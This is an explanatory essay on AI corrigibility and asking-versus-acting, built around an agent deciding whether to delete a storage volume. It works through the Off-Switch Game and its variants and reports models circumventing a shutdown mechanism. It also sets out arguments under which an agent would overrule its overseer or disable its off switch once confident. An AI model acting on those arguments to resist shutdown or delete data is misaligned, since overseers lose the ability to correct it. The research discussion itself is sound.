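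People with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9 per cent. Experienced users also let the agent act without approving each step in over 40 per cent of sessions, compared with about 20 per cent for new users. Anthropic explains that experienced users switch from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary, although they may also take on harder tasks.

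A language model classified why Claude Code stopped and why people interrupted it. Claude Code stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of cases, and to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13 per cent. People interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases. The agent could probably have prevented some of those interruptions by asking, as it should have, but in others it may have had no reason to suspect a problem.

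These counts can't show whether the agent asked about the right things, as Anthropic acknowledges. If complex tasks contain five times as many important gaps as simple ones, an agent that asks twice as often on the complex ones is missing a larger share of the gaps. The counts also leave out mistakes that nobody notices in time. A deletion like the one at PocketOS might involve neither a question nor an interruption. To estimate how often this happens, a developer could have someone who knows the facts review a random sample of the actions the agent took without asking.

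Averages are also a poor guide to rare, serious decisions. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 per cent of the actions agents take through its API are irreversible, so an agent could ask at the right times in nearly all its work and still never ask before an irreversible action.

### What a sound test should vary

A good test changes one condition at a time and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour to match. Suppose the agent's credence that the volume is unused is 0.95, the owner is always right, and asking loses 3 units of utility. The agent should ask. Each of the other rows changes one condition.

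| Case | Value of the owner's answer | Loss from asking | Best course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 5 | 3 | Ask |
| An undo window cuts the loss from a wrong deletion to 10 | 0.5 | 3 | Delete |
| The owner is busy | 5 | 6 | Delete |
| A search that loses 1 would settle the question | 5 | 3 | Search |
| The owner is right 80 per cent of the time | 2.1 | 3 | Delete |
| The owner takes five days to reply, and each day loses 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 | Delete |

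An agent that always deleted the volume would be right in four of these six cases. A test should therefore also include changes in the other direction, such as a busy owner becoming free, and score agents by how much utility they lose rather than how many cases they get right.

Ask2Decide and HiL-Bench cover only some of these conditions. Ask2Decide caps every loss at 1, so a plan that destroyed a database would score the same as one that returned a vehicle late. In HiL-Bench, every gap makes the task fail if it is left unfilled. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the storage volume case, because it studies how agents overstep their limits when instructions for managing computer systems leave something out.

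In both Ask2Decide and HiL-Bench, only the operator or simulated person has the missing facts, so an agent loses nothing by asking before it searches. A better test would put some facts in the records, leave others out, and include a few outdated records. The agent would then have to judge whether searching was worthwhile and whether to trust what it found.

The people in these tests are also unusually reliable. Ask2Decide's realistic operator often withholds a correction, but only 1.1 per cent of its answers to direct questions were wrong or invented. A tester could make some operators less accurate, give the agent each operator's past record, and see whether it relies less on the inaccurate ones. When operators reply late, the tester should also record what the agent does while it waits. Otherwise an agent could get credit for asking whether a volume is in use even if it deleted the volume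 before the answer arrived.

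## Whether the value of information makes an agent defer to its overseer

An agent that asks whether anyone uses a storage volume still decides for itself what to do with the answer, whereas an agent that defers does whatever its overseer decides. The difference matters most when the overseer wants to switch the agent off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell points out, an agent with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent that, because it can't finish its task once it is off.

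Russell and several colleagues argue that the value of information can remove an agent's reason to resist being switched off. Suppose an agent wants whatever its overseer wants but is unsure what that is. If the overseer reaches for the off switch, that is evidence that the agent's plan was bad, so the agent would leave the switch alone even without a rule requiring it to.

### The Off-Switch Game

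Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, present the argument as a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human. The human knows U, and the robot has only credences about it. The robot moves first and has three options:

1. Act without consulting the human, perhaps by disabling the off switch. This is worth U.
2. Tell the human what it plans to do, and wait. The human either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.
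3. Switch itself off, which is worth 0.

The robot's goal is to maximize the human's utility. A rational human lets the robot act if the action's utility to the human, U, is at least 0 and switches it off otherwise, so a robot that waits for the human's decision gets all the gains and avoids all the losses.

Neth works through an example of Russell's in which Rob, an AI assistant, considers booking Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob proposes the hotel and waits, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice will say yes, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. If she says no, the value is 0, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

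In general, waiting beats the better of the other two options by

min { P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }

The first quantity is the expected gain the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the expected loss it would risk by acting at once. For the hotel they are 18 and 8, so waiting is better than switching off by 18 and better than acting at once by 8. Neither quantity can be negative, which proves the theorem that, with a rational human, the robot never does worse by waiting. It does strictly better if it gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has negative value.

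The game is about uncertainty over what a person wants, but the same arithmetic applies to uncertainty about facts. If the overseer knows whether the volume is in use, the agent gains 5 by deferring, as much as it gains from the perfect check.

The human's choice is informative only if it depends on what the action is worth. If Alice said no at random half the time, waiting would be worth 5, so Rob should book at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare an off switch pressed at random to a lightning strike, from which the robot learns nothing about its plan.

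### A small chance of a misleading answer

The theorem holds no matter how confident the robot is, but the gain from waiting can become very small. In another of Neth's examples, Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, so Rob is 90 per cent sure that she would like it. Booking at once is worth 40, and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

Now suppose there is a probability ε that Alice's answer is misleading, whether or not she would like the hotel. Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. If Rob defers, the possible outcomes are:

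| Would Alice like the hotel? | Answer | Probability | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 × (1 − ε) | 45 |
| Yes | No | 0.9 × ε | 0 |
| No | No | 0.1 × (1 − ε) | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0.1 × ε | −5 |

Deferring is therefore worth

40.5 × (1 − ε) − 0.5 × ε = 40.5 − 41ε

This is more than 40 only if ε is less than 0.5/41, or about 1.2 per cent. If Alice's answers are less reliable than that, Rob should book without asking.

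The limit is so low because a mistaken "no" loses 45 on average, while a correct "no" saves only 5. A mistaken "no" also has nine times as many chances to occur. Neth adds that a similar example exists for any chance of a misleading answer, however small, if Rob is confident enough about the hotel.

### Learning and deferring

Rob satisfies every condition of Good's theorem in this example, so it should never give up anything to avoid hearing Alice's answer. It may still refuse to defer because, as Neth points out, learning and deferring give Rob different options. Rob can still book the hotel after Alice says no if it has only learned her answer, but not if it has deferred to her.

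Suppose Rob hears "no" and books anyway. This contributes

0.9 × ε × 45 − 0.1 × (1 − ε) × 5 = 41ε − 0.5

to its expected utility, which is positive when ε is above the same 1.2 per cent. Below that figure, Rob would do what Alice says even if it were free to overrule her, so learning and deferring are worth the same. Above it, they differ. At an ε of 2 per cent, deferring is worth 39.68 and learning is worth 40, because Rob will listen to Alice and then book the hotel whatever she says.

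The value of information therefore gives an agent a reason to listen to its overseer, but it gives a reason to obey only when the agent would have agreed after listening. The same is true of the storage volume, where the agent should defer only to an overseer reliable enough for a warning to change its mind. (An agent that turns down free information, for one of the reasons discussed earlier, may not even listen.)

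One reply is that Rob is right to overrule Alice when her answer is probably a mistake. Neth accepts this if Rob's initial credences are reasonable. But the game was supposed to help designers who can't specify exactly what people want, and giving an agent the right initial credences about what people want is presumably just as hard. In an example Neth takes from Russell, an AI system has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the system is confident enough that people would accept this, and doubts their answers enough, it won't ask.

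### When answers cost something or the game continues

The theorem also assumes that the human loses nothing by answering. Consulting Alice is worth 8 in the first hotel example but only 0.5 in the second. If reading the message and replying makes her worse off by 1, Rob should book the hotel in the second example without asking.

An agent that asked permission for every trivial step would be useless, so acting without asking isn't necessarily a failure of oversight. The game has only one option for acting without permission, so it doesn't distinguish a robot that doesn't ask from one that disables its off switch. In practice, an agent can delete a temporary file without asking and still stop when someone tells it to.

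Repeated play gives an agent a more direct reason to resist being switched off. When the human switches off the robot in the one-round game, the robot loses only an action the human didn't want. Suppose instead that an agent has forty more volumes to review after the first, and that proposing each deletion to a well-informed overseer is worth 9.5. If the overseer switches the agent off when it proposes deleting the first volume, the agent can infer that the deletion would have been a mistake, but it still estimates that staying on to review the other forty is worth 380.

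With only two answers, the agent can't tell whether the overseer objects to one deletion or to the whole job. A designer can reduce this problem by giving the overseer a third answer, "not this one, but carry on". If a rational overseer still switched the agent off, the agent could infer that the overseer thought the remaining work wasn't worth doing either.

### Overseers who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. The human lets an action worth U go ahead with probability

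1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where β measures how unreliable the human is. At a β of 0 the human is perfectly rational, and as β grows the choice approaches a coin toss.

With the storage volume's payoffs and a β of 50, the overseer blocks 45 per cent of the good deletions and lets through 12 per cent of the bad ones. At a credence of 0.95, deferring to this overseer is still worth about 4.63, slightly more than the 4.5 for deleting at once. Deferring stops being worthwhile when β reaches about 54. An overseer that makes many mistakes can therefore still be worth deferring to, if few of them are serious.

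If the robot's credences about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

σ² × (average slope of the approval curve) − |μ| × (probability of a correction)

A correction is a decision that overrides what the robot would otherwise have done. The second term is the value that random corrections would lose on average. The first term offsets this loss to the extent that the robot is uncertain and the human is more likely to approve actions of higher value. A less certain robot can therefore defer to a less reliable human without losing value on average.

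Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge its driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

An overseer can also look less rational than they are. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a person who has to choose between two options that they can't compare. The person may choose differently on different days without making a mistake. An agent that expects a fixed ranking will treat the reversals as errors, and so have less reason to defer to that person. Letting people answer "I can't compare these" would avoid this.

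### When the agent is wrong about its overseer

All these calculations use the agent's model of the overseer, which may be wrong. Suppose the overseer is right 95 per cent of the time but the agent thinks the figure is 60 per cent. If the agent has a credence of 0.95 that the volume is unused, it will delete the volume without deferring, for an expected utility of 4.5. Given the overseer's actual accuracy, deferring would have had an expected utility of 8.78.

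The overseer may not be able to correct this by objecting, because the agent uses the same faulty model to interpret the objection. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, makes a related point in a reply to michaelcohen (2023) in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*. To learn what someone wants, an agent must assume how likely each behaviour is under each set of preferences. Shah argues that this assumption isn't a fact about the world that the agent could discover, so a designer can't ensure that it is right. It is also hard to guarantee that the person's real preferences are among those the agent considers.

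If an agent treated its overseer as perfectly reliable in order to be safe, it would defer even to a toddler. Neth adds that an agent that can't imagine people sending misleading signals will be bad at many real tasks, such as negotiation, so developers are unlikely to deploy it in important roles.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything that matters. But an agent that has read a company's deployment records may know things that its overseer doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, shows that such an agent may have a reason not to defer even to a perfectly rational human.

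In their main example, an assistant has written code to delete some files. The user's operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only the user knows which. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Running it has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
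| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell which kind of code it has written. A user with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code would be worth −1 on average, and a user with version 2.0 should accept, because running it would be worth 2 on average. Always asking is therefore worth 1 on average. The assistant does best by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. A user who is asked then knows that the code is modern, and accepts only with version 2.0. This plan is worth 7/4 on average.

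Giving the user more information can make the assistant ask less, because it makes a better division of the work possible. Garber and colleagues describe a variant with three versions of the operating system, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant always to ask, for an expected payoff of 1. If the user can see the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one kind of code without asking and ask about the other, for an expected payoff of 4/3.

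Communication solves the problem in the first example. If the assistant could attach the words "this is legacy code" or "this is modern code" to every request, the user could approve exactly the two safe combinations, and always asking would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant which can pass on everything it has observed can always defer without loss. But when the assistant can pass on only part of what it has observed, allowing it to communicate more can make it defer less.

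Even asking doesn't help if the overseer ignores what the question implies. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that plans to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way. Going ahead would be worth −840 to the operator, compared with +430 if the shelf were sound. The operator can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a hazard, so by her estimate the plan is worth

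0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49

If the operator treats a question from the robot as routine, she will tell it to go ahead. Asking reduces the payoff by 100, so a robot that expects this answer doesn't ask, and the shelf collapses.

The result is different if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator then learns of the danger from the question and stops the robot. The robot is unsure of her priorities and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that she would want it to stop. Asking is still worthwhile, because it saves 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average when there is a hazard. In Tong's example, the robot should ask as long as that chance is above about 12 per cent.

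A question loses this meaning if the robot asks too often. The operator will intervene only if she puts the chance of a hazard above about 34 per cent. If the robot also asked in more than about 84 per cent of the safe cases, a question would no longer raise her estimate that far. An agent that asks for approval at every step therefore has to say what it has found, because its overseer learns nothing from the request alone.

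### When the agent has nothing left to learn

Uncertainty about what people want isn't enough to make an agent ask. michaelcohen points out that an agent which expects to learn nothing more will act as if it were certain that the right utility function was the average of all those it considers possible, weighted by its credences. If Rob can't reach Alice or find out what she thinks in any other way, it no longer has a reason to wait. It will book the first hotel, for an average of 10, even though it is as uncertain as before.

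michaelcohen suggests that safety proposals should rely on expected information gain instead of uncertainty. This is closer to the right condition, but still not enough. As with the question of which team created the volume, an agent can expect to learn a lot without expecting any of it to change its decision. An agent has a reason to defer only if the overseer's answer might change what it does.

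This reason tends to weaken as the agent learns. Consider an overseer who is right 95 per cent of the time about whether a volume is in use:

| Agent's credence that the volume is unused | Delete at once | Defer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4.50 | 8.78 |
| 0.99 | 8.90 | 9.36 |
| 0.999 | 9.89 | 9.49 |

When its credence is above about 0.995, the agent expects to do better by not deferring. It may have reached that credence by reading the deployment records, without ever consulting the overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out sources of information other than the overseer. If such sources exist, a robot might have a reason to disable its off switch, learn what it can from them, and then decide for itself.

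An agent that has learned all it can about its overseer's preferences no longer needs the overseer. People who work on AI safety call this the problem of fully updated deference. Shah doesn't find the problem very compelling. He thinks that if the agent's initial credences included the truth and it interpreted the evidence correctly, it would be fine for it to act on what it had learned, even if it prevented people from shutting it down. He describes such an agent as "aligned but not corrigible", where a corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. He worries that nobody knows how to ensure that those two conditions hold.

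michaelcohen replies that the agent would also need a good grasp of what people want by the time it stopped learning much. Shah agrees with the general idea but says the grasp needn't be perfect. A household robot doesn't have to find the best possible cleaning schedule, as long as it cleans fairly regularly. That standard suits cleaning better than it suits deleting data, where one mistake can lose more than many correct decisions gain.

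A designer also can't solve the problem by making the agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that received a noisy signal of what its user wanted. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the real noise in the signal. Uncertainty beyond that point made it more likely to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

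### Building deference in

If an agent's reasons to defer can disappear as it learns, a designer can try to give it a reason that doesn't depend on learning. Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) proposes an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. These include preferences about the agent itself, such as wanting it to stop when the overseer presses the off button and not to lie. The agent turns off because the overseer wants it to, not because the button press changed its estimate of whether its plan was good.

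This protects against some of the errors described above. An agent needs a detailed model of a company to predict what the company would want done with an old database, but a much simpler model to predict that a person who presses the off button wants the agent to turn off. Christiano argues that an agent considering a manipulative plan should also find it easy to predict that the overseer would object, and that more capable agents will be better at such predictions.

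Christiano contrasts this with an agent that shares its overseer's long-term values and accepts correction only because correction serves those values. If that agent is even slightly wrong about the values, it and the overseer become opponents, because each correction interferes with its goals. The kind of agent he proposes has a reason to let people fix such errors, because even if it knows its overseer's preferences only roughly, it knows that the overseer would like it to know them better. Christiano therefore expects that a designer only needs to build an agent close enough to the intended one, and that corrections will fix the remaining errors.

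The proposal depends on reliably training the disposition into the agent. According to Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people shouldn't rely on such a disposition unless it is simple enough to write down and check, because an agent that seemed corrigible while it was less capable than people might behave very differently once it was more capable. Christiano disagrees about how the disposition would work inside the agent, but he grants that a learned disposition can fail in situations unlike its training.

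Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, writes the priority down explicitly. His agent maximizes a weighted sum of five separate scores, in descending order of weight:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting for the human's decision, −1 for acting without it or for switching itself off.
2. Keeping the off switch working.
3. Telling the truth.
4. Avoiding actions that close off future options.
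5. Doing the task.

The weight on deference must be large enough that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer. If task payoffs can be as large as 100 in either direction, as with the storage volume, Nayebi's conditions require the weight on deference to be more than 400 times the weight on the task. An agent that deletes a volume without waiting then loses over 800 on the first score, while the best and worst results of the task differ by at most 110, so the agent will wait whether its credence is 0.95 or 0.999999.

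Nayebi proves that in the one-round game this agent always waits, whatever each side knows and however unreliable the human is. In Garber and colleagues' file example, waiting every time would reduce the payoff from 7/4 to 1 if the agent couldn't send messages. But Nayebi's agent can send them, and its third score requires them to be true. If it says which kind of code it has written, a rational user can get the full payoff of 2.

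Benavoli and colleagues also give the shutdown instruction priority over the task, but make that priority infinite, so that no task could outweigh it. The agent should then prefer to shut down if the overseer says "shut down", and to stay on if the overseer says to stay on. With finite weights, a designer has to know in advance how large the task payoffs could be. An agent with weights set for a maximum payoff of 100 might stop deferring if it met a payoff of 100,000.

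Current language models don't reliably give shutdown this priority. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which a model worked through a series of tasks and learned that it would be shut down when it started the next one. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes circumvented the shutdown mechanism to keep working. Most were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence, than when it was in the user's message. More uncertainty about people's preferences probably wouldn't have helped, because the models had been told explicitly to allow shutdown and didn't have to infer what the overseer wanted.

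Nayebi proves that an agent can do harm on average even if it is fully corrigible, and so guaranteed to defer to its overseer. He also proves that an agent can do good on average without being corrigible. To show that his agent benefits people, he has to assume that the overseer is vigilant, meaning that they refuse whenever going ahead would be worse in expectation than shutting down, given what they know.

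This is a demanding assumption. Suppose a volume is as likely to be in use as not, and the overseer has a check that is right 80 per cent of the time. When the check returns "unused", the probability that the volume is unused rises only to 0.8, below the 0.909 that deletion requires, so a vigilant overseer refuses. Nayebi's agent would defer to this overseer, but it would also defer to one who approves whenever the check returns "unused", which gives an expected loss of 6.

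A model that learns the five scores from data will make errors, and Nayebi's bound on the probability of failure grows with the size of those errors. He notes that existing measures of truthfulness and side effects work for short chats but will need better data for agents that run for hours. He also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate the rules, for example after an attacker has modified it. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, however.

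### Whether an agent should always obey

The case against building agents to defer is that people make mistakes. An agent that obeys every mistaken order serves its overseer less well than one that sometimes recognizes the mistake and doesn't obey. Neth reports that Milli and colleagues argued in 2017 that AI agents shouldn't always defer when people behave irrationally.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.999 that a storage volume is unused, and its overseer is right 95 per cent of the time. This credence may be accurate, or the agent may be overconfident and the true probability only 0.95.

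| | Probability really is 0.999 | Probability really is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 9.89 | 4.50 |
| Defer | 9.49 | 8.78 |

If the agent is right about its own reliability, always deferring loses about 0.40 per decision, because the overseer blocks many good deletions for each bad one they catch. If the agent is overconfident, not deferring loses about 4.28 per decision. By these figures, a designer should make the agent defer if the probability that it is overconfident in this way is above about 9 per cent.

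An agent that knew about this risk could do the same calculation. If it thought there was a 10 per cent chance that its 0.999 should be 0.95, its overall credence would drop to 0.994 and it would defer without any rule. The two sides therefore disagree only about agents that misjudge their own reliability, and about who can tell whether an agent does.

People who want deference to depend on the agent's estimate of its worth argue that the remedy for overconfidence is better calibration. They object that a fixed rule would keep blocking good decisions long after the agent had become more reliable than its overseer, and would make the agent obey people who don't understand the situation, such as a toddler in a car the agent is driving. People who want deference built in argue that an agent most needs an overseer when its estimates are wrong, and that such an agent is also likely to be wrong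 about whether it needs one. A rule that applies only when the agent agrees that it should would therefore fail when the overseer is most needed.

Evidence about an agent's reliability can partly settle whether it should defer. A developer who has compared thousands of the agent's confident judgements with the facts can estimate how often they are wrong without relying on the agent's own assessment. Such a record is less useful for rare and irreversible decisions, where there are few past cases to count and each mistake does lasting damage, so the case for deference is stronger.

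The case for deferring is also stronger for orders to stop than for permission to go ahead. If an agent is wrong to obey an order to leave the volume alone, it can still delete the volume later, whereas wrongly acting on permission to delete it may destroy the data permanently. A designer could therefore make the agent obey every order to stop, but let it decline an approved deletion that it thinks is a mistake and decide when a question is worth the overseer's time.

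Such a rule has little downside only where stopping is safe. Nayebi's proof of benefit assumes that shutting down does no harm on average. That is reasonable for an agent tidying a cloud account, but not for a car in the middle of a motorway, or for an agent that has copied half of a database to a new volume and deleted the original as it went.
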